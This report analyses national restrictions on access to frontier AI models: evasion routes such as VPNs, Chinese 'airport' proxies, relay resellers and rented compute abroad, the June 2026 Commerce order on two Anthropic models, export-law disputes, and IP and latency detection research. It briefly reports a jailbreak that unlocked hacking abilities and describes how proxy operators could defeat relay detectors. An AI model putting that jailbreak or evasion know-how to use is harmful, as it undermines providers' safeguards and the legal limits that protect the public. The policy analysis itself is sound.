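# Preventing the use of VPNs and other countries' services to get round national limits on access to frontier AI models

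## What is restricted, who is kept out, and the main ways round

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Most people use one by sending text over the internet to a company, the provider, which runs the model on its servers and sends back an answer. Several providers refuse this service to people and firms in particular countries, including China and Russia, and for a time in 2026 the United States government required a licence for some of it. A restricted country is one whose residents or firms are barred from a model by law or by a provider's terms. These limits are hard to enforce because a request can come from anywhere, and someone in a restricted country can pose as a customer elsewhere, buy from a middleman or work through a company abroad.

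### What crosses the border

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produced and that determine its answers. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and only text passes between the provider and the customer. A customer opens an account, enters payment details and gets a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The customer's software sends each request, with the key, through the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel for requests from outside software. The server checks the key, runs the text through the weights, returns an answer and bills the account for the number of tokens, or small units of text, in the request and the answer. A chat website works in much the same way, with a login in place of the key.

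Once a chip has reached a restricted country, it can be used there for years without anyone's further permission, so the exporter's one good chance to stop it is before shipment. Model weights are even harder to control once they have left the developer, because anyone with a copy of the file can duplicate it, pass it on and, with enough hardware, run it. Developers of open-weight models publish this file deliberately, and limits on location have little effect after that. A provider that hosts its model has much more control, because it decides whether to serve each request and can close an account it previously misjudged. However, requests cross borders in seconds with no customs check, and the provider has to judge the customer from whatever information arrives with the request.

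The customer does keep the model's answers, though, and can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A laboratory that collects enough answers can reproduce part of the model's ability in another country without obtaining its weights.

The settled view in US export law has been that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions behind this view, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS once gave the same advice about renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS has since changed its position on both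 points, and lawyers dispute whether Congress ever gave it the power to do so.

### Two kinds of restriction

The usual restriction is a provider's own list of supported countries. OpenAI publishes such a list for its API, and anyone who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers it to others there, risks losing their account. The company also blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside the list, as it warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Such a list is a contract term that the provider can change quickly and enforce without a court order, but the usual penalty for evading it is only the loss of the account.

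Under a government licence requirement, the provider breaks the law if it serves someone it has no licence to serve. The requirement can also restrict access by nationality instead of location. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, since withdrawn, covered access to two Anthropic models by every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks as reasons for its restrictions. It argued that authoritarian governments can compel firms under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those firms operate. It said such firms could also use its models to build applications that end up serving a military, or distil the models to speed up development of their own. The concern may be reasonable, but Anthropic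 gave no example of a subsidiary that had done any of these things, so the size of the risk is unknown.

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised a narrower concern, writing that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown says the background was a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

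Asked about Anthropic's 2025 announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the case, but that China opposes turning technology and trade into political weapons and that doing so benefits nobody. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports his reply and also cites Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, who thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the Chinese groups concerned had already been choosing domestic models. If he is right, the restriction deprives those groups of little, while Anthropic loses little revenue.

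China also blocks access from its own side. In spring 2025, Qian found in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that Beijing had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but that its national internet filter also blocked other American models. A person in Shanghai who disguises a connection may therefore be getting past two barriers, only one of which the American provider controls.

### OpenAI's cut-off of July 2024

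The first large test of a provider's list of supported countries came when OpenAI began to enforce its existing one. China had never been on the list, but requests from China still went through. The newsletter item *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models* cites a Securities Times report that OpenAI had blocked some disguised connections but had enforced its limits lightly. An unnamed industry insider told the South China Morning Post that Chinese start-ups were building apps on OpenAI's models and paying to use them.

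On 24 June 2024, users in China began receiving emails from OpenAI saying that they were in an unsupported region and that the company would take additional measures against API traffic from such regions from 9 July, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*. Chinese competitors responded within a day or two. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that Alibaba's cloud arm offered 22 million free tokens and help with switching, and that nearly ten other developers also made offers. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, offered 150 million tokens. Baidu promised to match a customer's OpenAI usage and to move developers at no cost, though it still charged for further training and custom work, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024).

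Users in China got round the block from the start. On 10 July, its first full day, Jiang's *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* reported on seven developers across China who were still using OpenAI's models through disguised connections or third-party services. The newspaper also tested a Chinese service that advertised ChatGPT access, and got through. Large Chinese companies had a more reputable route through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which Qian found was still serving them OpenAI's models from data centres outside China as late as spring 2025.

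Evidence from seven anonymous developers and one test shows that a determined person could get access, but not how many others gave up and took the free tokens, which is the number that matters to a provider or a government. Jiang's developers were themselves planning to use domestic models.

The cut-off also affected people who were not trying to get round the limits. *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a post by a developer on OpenAI's forum, describes a dispute that ended when support staff explained that part of the app's traffic, probably about 5%, had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau. The app ran on a network that handles requests at many sites around the world, and the developer had never thought to filter users by country. The developer complained that OpenAI took a long time to explain the problem.

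### Five routes

To locate a customer, a provider first checks the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Commercial databases match most addresses to a country. A proxy is a machine that relays traffic, so the provider sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. A VPN (virtual private network) relays all of a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, while a residential proxy relays traffic through a household connection, so that it looks like an ordinary home user's. Checking addresses is not enough, because other ways round the limits don't disguise the address.

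| Route | What the provider sees | Which check could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised location (VPN or residential proxy) | An address in a supported country | Lists of known VPN addresses; comparison with other signs of place, such as the country of the payment card |
| Borrowed identity | The name, papers or payment card of a permitted person | Verification of identity, repeated after sign-up, to test whether the person who passed is the one using the account |
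| Relay service (an unauthorised reseller that forwards customers' requests through accounts it controls) | Accounts that look like ordinary customers, with the traffic of many strangers inside them | Comparison across accounts: common payment details, matching timing, more use than one person could produce |
| Foreign subsidiary or cloud platform | A lawfully registered company in a third country, or only the platform's record of a customer | Questions about who owns and controls the customer; checks by the platform |
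| Rented computing power abroad | Nothing, since no request reaches the provider; the chip supplier sees a sale to a data centre | Questions to the data centre about who its customers are |

People combine these methods. Residents of Hong Kong, which Anthropic does not serve, commonly pair a foreign address with foreign payment details, and in early October 2026 many of them reported losing their accounts. One posted an email in which Anthropic's safety team cited suspicious signals. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the South China Morning Post, gives no count of the bans, and Anthropic had announced no new policy. Every check in the table also produces false positives, meaning that it wrongly flags or blocks some permitted users. For example, OpenAI warns customers from supported countries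 that they may have trouble logging in while they travel, and that the error can persist after they come home.

On the fourth route, the provider may not hold the information. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports, citing the company's filing, that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the clouds of Amazon and Google, which collect payment from the customers.

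Unlike the other ways round, rented computing power gives no access to the restricted model. It gives a laboratory the means to train or run a substitute, perhaps with distilled answers as part of the training material. The practice grew out of the controls on chips. Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this and suggests that some of the chips were also smuggled into China. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule against the practice. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from China or another listed country, and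 that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

### Three evaders

Who the user is matters more than which route they take. A single user, such as a student who wants help with code, needs a few dozen answers a day, can put up with interruptions, and can get access at a low price. In spring 2025 Qian found a month of Claude's paid tier on China's largest shopping platform for 199 yuan (27 dollars) with an official account, or for 65 yuan (9 dollars) through a shared site that needed no VPN. Anthropic itself charged 20 dollars. The busiest seller had made more than 50,000 sales. The trade has kept growing since, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

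Firms want lasting access, an invoice and some assurance about who reads their data. They also have foreign offices and lawyers, so they tend to use the fourth route. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Some of this use was within Anthropic's terms when it began, because the company accepted Chinese-owned subsidiaries in supported countries until it changed those terms in September 2025. Firms also have contracts and a reputation abroad to lose, so a clear rule can deter them even where detection is poor.

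Distillation requires a great many answers, so a laboratory or state agency doing it will find its use hard to hide. It also needs far more accounts than a student, who needs twelve a year if he loses one every month. The number of accounts needed is roughly the total number of requests divided by the number each account can make before it is shut down, which is the daily number it can make without standing out multiplied by the days it survives. Suppose a laboratory wants ten million answers and makes 200 requests a day from each account. It needs about 1,700 accounts if each lasts thirty days, and 50,000 if each lasts one day. Each account needs an identity and a means of payment.

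The figures are invented, but they show how a restriction can fail against the first evader and still matter against the third. Faster bans inconvenience the student and multiply the laboratory's costs. Providers seem able to act quickly against large-scale copying. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* reports that Anthropic claimed in October 2026 to have banned some accounts within two hours of their starting to distil. The US rule on rented computing applies only above a threshold equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so it does not cover small renters. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes that figure from TechCrunch.

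The first weakness in this argument is that some harms require very little use of a model. An intelligence service that wants one working exploit may get it in an afternoon from a single account, so a restriction that stops 95% of the traffic can still fail to prevent that harm. A limit meant to slow distillation can work despite leaks that would defeat a limit on hacking tools, so whoever drafts a limit has to decide early which purpose it serves.

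The other is that the evaders share suppliers. A relay service mixes requests from thousands of students, whose use looks harmless individually, with those of anyone else who pays, so a laboratory that buys through it can hide its requests among theirs.

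## Writing a restriction that providers can carry out

Anyone drafting a limit on access to a model has to decide what it covers, whom it bars, what the provider must do and by when. These choices determine whether the provider can comply by blocking only the barred customers or has to switch the model off for everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote an order that Anthropic thought it could obey only by switching off access for everyone.

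### The order of June 2026

Anthropic announced two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* notes. Mythos 5 was strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version of it for the general public, with safeguards meant to block such work. Three days after the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which is how the Commerce Department tells one company that a stated export needs a licence. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before it sent or released either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

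The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

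The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious it was. Spencer Fane reports that Amazon researchers had used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

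BIS has said little more since then. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. A week later, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the jailbreak.

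On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not change the restriction on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). As worded, the letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model with the stronger hacking abilities again, but not the one with the safeguards.

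Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the withdrawal, which expressly covered releases to foreign persons inside the United States. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

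### What the limit covers

Rozenshtein distinguishes between limits on a model's weights, on particular answers and on any use of the model, and considers weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Weights are also the easiest to police, since the provider holds the files and can record who opens them. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so limiting access to them protects against theft and transfer without restricting remote use. Such a limit affects the provider's own foreign staff rather than its customers.

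The United States wrote such a limit in January 2025, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. A legal summary on Mondaq sets out the terms. The control list entry, ECCN 4E091 (an export control classification number, which identifies a type of controlled item), covered the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Exports to any country needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default for most destinations outside a group of approved countries. Companies based in the approved countries could use a licence exception if they met certain conditions. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on certain American-controlled hardware.

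It had three exclusions:

- weights that a developer had already published;
- closed models trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model;
- closed models built on published weights, if the extra training stayed within 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

Under the second of these exclusions, the threshold would rise without anyone amending the rule. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the control would no longer cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This is sensible because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one.

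The threshold is easy to apply because a provider knows how many operations it used to train a model, but it is a poor guide to danger. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added, so a count of operations would have put them in the same class, although they differed greatly in what they would do for a customer. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria.

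4E091 never had any practical effect. The Trump administration announced its end on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement was only a promise not to enforce the rule, although several later accounts treat it as the repeal. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power formally removed 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms the removal and gives 19 November as the effective date.

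A limit on answers targets the harm most closely, because it leaves harmless uses alone. But the provider has to judge every answer, in practice with automatic filters that block some harmless answers and let some harmful ones through. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and that someone would probably find a general way past them one day. The provider also often lacks context. For example, a request to find flaws in code can come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone planning to break in.

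Existing law may already restrict some of a model's answers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that an answer can sometimes count as controlled technology, whether or not the model itself does. For example, testing what an unreleased model knows about chemical or biological weapons could release controlled information to the employee who runs the test.

A limit on access is the bluntest of these choices, since the customer loses the whole model. But a provider can apply it without reading the model's answers, because it only needs to know whose account to close. The Commerce Department chose this option in June, although it has the weakest basis in export law.

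### Whether access is an export

The letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both apply only if there is an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that neither establishes that letting someone use a hosted model is one.

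For users inside the United States, the order depended on the concept of a deemed export. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Under this rule, an engineer who shows a controlled design to a visiting colleague from Brazil has exported it to Brazil. The dispute is over whether a model's answer "releases" the model in the same sense.

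BIS's older opinions on cloud services, starting with BIS (2009), suggest that it does not, provided the customer receives no technology or source code. BIS (2014) considered an online store whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it, much as they would use a hosted model. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* interprets this opinion, the third in the series, as completing the case that cloud services need no export authorisation.

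Harvard Law Review adds an argument from BIS's 2016 rule on the meaning of "release". BIS explained there that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees text and learns nothing directly about its weights or design.

The government's best reply is probably that a model's answers transfer some of its technology if a laboratory can use them to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue this and responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source. It would be odd to treat the laborious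 extraction of a model differently. The distillation argument also fits a laboratory collecting millions of answers far better than a lawyer in Toronto asking for help with a contract.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explains how to build a hacking tool might meet that definition, and the provider would clearly have released it to the user. But the letter named the two models without specifying any category of answer or the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but he thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

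The House complicated the government's position in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. The bill had not become law by November.

The military-intelligence provision raises a different problem. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis. However, the provision applies to particular countries and users, and the lawyers know of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

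Four House members from both parties asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That may be right under the regulation, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question, which was about the statute.

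Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026), and argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The department withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of the lawsuit's urgency.

The objections look stronger than the defence for ordinary customers, but they are much weaker for employees who handle the weights. Even the Harvard Law Review essay treats such access as a probable release of technology. The essay considers sanctions law an even weaker legal basis, although the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. This is partly because the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

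The order was effective in the short run despite the legal doubt, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and negotiated instead of suing. Legal doubt matters more for a restriction meant to last for years, since a single ruling could void it after providers have paid for the checks.

### Whom to bar

A drafter can define the barred group by users' location, residence, nationality or intentions, or, for companies, by who owns them.

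| Criterion | What a provider can check | What it cannot establish | Who loses out wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The address of the connection; the country of the payment card | Where the person is, if a relay hides the address | Permitted users who are travelling |
| Residence | Proof of a home address | Whether the person still lives there, or lent the papers to someone else | Recent arrivals without local papers |
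| Nationality | Passports and immigration documents | Whether the person who showed them is the one typing | Permitted people who won't or can't send documents |
| Ownership | Company registers; a firm's statement about its parent | Hidden owners, or control through contracts | Firms with complicated but harmless structures |
| End use | The stated purpose; patterns in the requests | What happens to the answers afterwards | Security researchers and others whose honest work looks suspicious |

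Location is the easiest criterion to apply, because every request comes with an IP address. Nationality is the most intrusive and is harder to apply. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with any organisation incorporated outside the country. A foreign passport therefore does not show whether its holder is a foreign person. Under the June order, a Canadian with US permanent residence could use Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague on a temporary work visa could not. A provider would need to know every user's immigration status and keep track of any changes.

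The order also applied to every foreign destination, so an American citizen working in Paris seems to have needed a licence too. Only US persons in the United States were clearly outside its scope, and a provider has to verify both location and status to identify them.

Despite this breadth, the definition did not treat a Chinese group's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware as a foreign person, although many of its employees might be. An ownership test would cover the subsidiary because it is based on the ultimate parent company. 4E091 used such a test, and the November 2026 rule does too. The test suits business accounts, where the provider already has a company name to look up, but it does not work for individuals, who have no parent company.

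End use is the criterion closest to what governments worry about, which is why the regulation cited in June is written around it. It is also the hardest for a provider to verify, because a hostile intelligence service will not identify itself, and defenders and attackers may send a model identical requests. An end-use restriction works best as grounds for acting on outside information, such as a government's warning about a particular customer.

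The nationality test also cut off access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company had already vetted. Rozenshtein thought this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. He also expected a lasting control of this kind to make it hard for American laboratories to keep foreign talent.

Administration officials had earlier tentatively proposed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report by The Information cited in Homeland Security News Wire. Yet a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. The Homeland Security News Wire article favours the memorandum's approach,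 and proposes published rules under which the depth of vetting depends on how sensitive a person's access is.

The 2025 control on weights had already dealt with part of this problem by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in approved countries from the deemed-export licence. The second letter of June 2026 went further for listed organisations by exempting their foreign employees. For these employees, a provider can check the employer against a list instead of checking each person.

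### What the provider must do, and by when

Even a good criterion becomes unworkable if the provider has to apply it without error. The main sentence of the June order required a licence before any release to a foreign person, with no allowance for a provider that checks carefully and still misses someone. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 40 million of them foreign persons, and a check identifies 99.9% of the foreign persons. It misses 40,000 people, each of them a possible violation. If the check also wrongly flags 1% of the 60 million permitted users, another 600,000 people lose a service they are allowed to use. These figures are invented, but Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale a cautious lawyer will recommend turning the model off.

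The alternative is to require providers to take specified steps. The November 2026 rule comes close to this for chips by requiring questions about a data centre's customers. Model providers could similarly be required to collect certain documents from business customers, screen names against a list, keep records and report suspicious accounts. A provider can complete these steps and prove that it did. But a customer with well-forged papers may pass every check, and the provider has little reason to do more than the rule requires, so the government has to revise the required steps as evaders adapt.

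A restriction has to give providers enough time to do what it requires. A company can disable a model in 90 minutes, and perhaps block some countries by IP address. In 2024 OpenAI gave users in unsupported regions 15 days' notice of a change that relied mainly on blocking traffic. The AI Diffusion Rule left about four months between publication and compliance, and the November 2026 rule gives data centres already serving restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence. Collecting and verifying documents from a large customer base probably takes months, particularly if the provider has never asked for them. Anthropic evidently had no citizenship check ready before the June shutdown, since it changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow for collecting data on citizenship and nationality, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

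Governments have a reason to give short notice. A laboratory warned two weeks ahead can spend that time collecting the model's answers, and if the model can produce working attacks, two weeks is a long time to leave it available. But an emergency measure need not cover everyone. A government could order a provider to block named customers or one dangerous function the same day, and allow several months for any measure that requires the provider to sort its users more generally.

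### Narrower designs

Is-informed letters are normally much more specific. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to require licences for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, often before a public restriction. A provider can screen for a named buyer in minutes without its other customers noticing. But a named organisation can come back under another name, so named lists work better against a large company with a reputation to protect than against an intelligence unit that already uses false identities.

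A trusted-partner list instead closes the model to everyone except approved organisations. The exemption of 26 June took this form. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, after a request from the government that DW also reports.

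The trusted-partner list is the simplest of these designs for a provider to enforce, and it suits a model whose hacking abilities are the main worry. But a small security firm or a foreign hospital cannot get access, however harmless its purpose. Axios notes that Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time, so even approved organisations have little assurance of keeping access.

Capability tiers apply stricter conditions only to models above some level. Regulators can set that level by counting training operations, though this has the weakness already described. Mayer Brown's analysis proposes that BIS first define the technical features that concern it, then publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the regular list. Developers would then know in advance whether a new model was covered. An executive order of 2 June 2026 similarly directs officials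 to develop tests of hacking ability that identify "covered frontier models". According to Spencer Fane, the benchmarking process is classified, so developers may have trouble predicting whether a model will be covered.

A government can also leave access open and require the model's safeguards to meet a standard. The June dispute ended in much this way. Spencer Fane, citing Anthropic's announcement, reports that Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and that a testing centre within the Commerce Department examined the safeguards and judged them very strong. A provider can meet such a requirement without knowing its users' nationalities, and a government can test whether it has done so. However, a filter that blocks one jailbreak may not block the next. Anthropic and several large technology companies have begun work on a common scale for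 the severity of jailbreaks, which could help drafters decide which jailbreaks justify a shutdown.

Whatever the design, the provider needs to know how the restriction ends. The House members asked what criteria would lead the department to lift the licence requirement and who would decide. Twelve days later Lutnick lifted it, based on commitments whose specific terms remain undisclosed. According to Spencer Fane, he set no criteria for reimposing it and provided for no hearing or appeal. Rasser would give the whole task to a new agency that reviews the security of frontier models and has emergency powers proportionate to the problem. He wants it to treat every developer alike and to be protected against capture by industry. Congress would have to create the agency by statute, so it would not be available in the next emergency.

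The US appears not to have followed up with a general rule on access to hosted models by the start of December 2026. The executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly creates no mandatory licence. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases, and that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

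The November 2026 rule regulates chips and data centres, but one part also concerns models. Holland & Knight reads BIS's explanation as covering a data centre that rents computing power to a permitted customer who provides advanced models to a Chinese company. Above the rule's size threshold, a supplier with reason to know of this arrangement needs a licence to send chips to the data centre. A provider that runs its models in a third country may therefore have to answer questions about its customers before the data centre it uses can get more chips.

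## Checking where a user is

A rule that bars people by location depends on the provider's guess about where they are. The provider sees an IP address, the timing of the traffic, some device settings, and the account's phone number and payment card. Any of these can make a permitted user appear to be in a barred location, and someone determined to evade the rule can change most of them.

### The address

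The cheapest check is IP geolocation, which is looking up a user's IP address in a commercial database of locations. Database providers start with records from the internet registries that allocate blocks of addresses to network operators, then add other evidence. A look-up stops people who make no effort to hide their location.

The databases make mistakes, partly because operators move blocks of addresses between countries and some company networks send all staff traffic through one office abroad. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that timing how long signals took to travel from several places located an address more reliably than the databases did.

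Even the advertised location of a VPN server can be false. *ICLab* (2019), which describes a platform for measuring internet censorship, tested servers that VPN companies advertised in 216 countries. The test assumes that data travels no faster than 153 kilometres per millisecond, so a server with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds can be at most 765 kilometres away. The researchers could confirm the advertised location for only 55 countries. The test was deliberately strict, so some of the other servers may have been where the companies claimed.

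Relays are a bigger problem, because the correct location of a relay doesn't show where its user is. Providers therefore also use lists of IP addresses that belong to VPN companies and data centres. People at home rarely connect from a data centre, so a data-centre address on a chat account suggests a relay. It is much weaker evidence on an API account, because business customers normally run their software on rented servers in data centres.

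Researchers can build lists of VPN servers by scanning the internet. *Characterizing the VPN Ecosystem in the Wild* (Maghsoudlou, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2023) found 9.8 million VPN servers by probing for four common protocols. But such a list misses servers that use other protocols, and it goes out of date as operators change addresses.

Chinese relay operators have organised their businesses around this weakness. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, studied the proxy subscriptions known in China as "airports", whose users reported paying a median of $2.80 a month. The customer usually connects to a server inside China, and the operator carries the traffic to an exit server abroad. Websites receive only the exit server's address. If a website blocks that server, the operator can replace it without the customer having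 to change anything.

In August 2025 the team tested 15 of these subscriptions from Beijing. Thirteen reached ChatGPT, 13 reached Claude and 10 reached Google's Gemini, but only six had full access to Netflix. Netflix turned away relays that the AI companies let through, so stricter screening of addresses was evidently possible. The test only checked whether a service appeared to be available, so it doesn't show how long an account would have lasted.

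### Delay and residential proxies

A website can also detect a relay from the timing of a connection. The relay itself answers some of the website's messages, while others travel on to the user's browser and back. On a direct connection, both kinds of message reach the same place and take about the same time. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of a user in India who reaches an American website through a relay in Canada. Messages to the browser take 250 milliseconds to go and return, but messages to the relay take only 35, and the gap of 215 milliseconds reveals the relay.

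The team flagged any connection with a gap above 50 milliseconds. This wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections, and the user on one of them had apparently forgotten that Apple's relay feature was on. With so few direct connections, the true rate of false flags could be between about 0.1% and 3%.

The method missed 136 of 964 VPN connections, or 14%. Ramesh and colleagues report a miss rate of 2.9% because they exclude, among others, relays within 650 miles of the user, which the method isn't designed to detect. That suits their aim of catching people who fake a distant location to earn advertising rewards, but a provider enforcing national limits can't ignore nearby relays, because a supported country may border a restricted one. For such a provider, 14% is the better guide. The method would probably detect a Hong Kong user who connects through Singapore, about 1,600 miles away.

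Residential proxies are harder to detect because their addresses belong to ordinary households. Proxy companies pay some people to relay traffic and pay app developers to include relay software in free games and weather apps, often without the phone owner's knowledge. According to *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026), one large network has more than 72 million residential addresses in 195 countries. Blocking such an address can also lock out the household it belongs to.

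Delay-based detection works against these proxies only while their operators don't try to evade it. When Ali's team simulated an operator who altered the timing of its traffic, the share of relayed connections that an existing detector caught fell from 99% to 8%. The team found no record of operators doing this so far, and thinks this is probably because nobody has tried hard to block them.

The researchers then built a detector that websites could use. It looks at the size and timing of the first 20 packets (small units of data) in a connection. In a test with 2,000 direct and 328 relayed connections, it caught 98% of the relayed ones and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the direct ones. But the team tested only one proxy network and generated the ordinary traffic with scripts that browsed 100 websites. They didn't test this version against an operator trying to evade detection, though they expected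 altered timing to make it less accurate. In a related test from an internet provider's position, the share caught fell from 94% to 66%.

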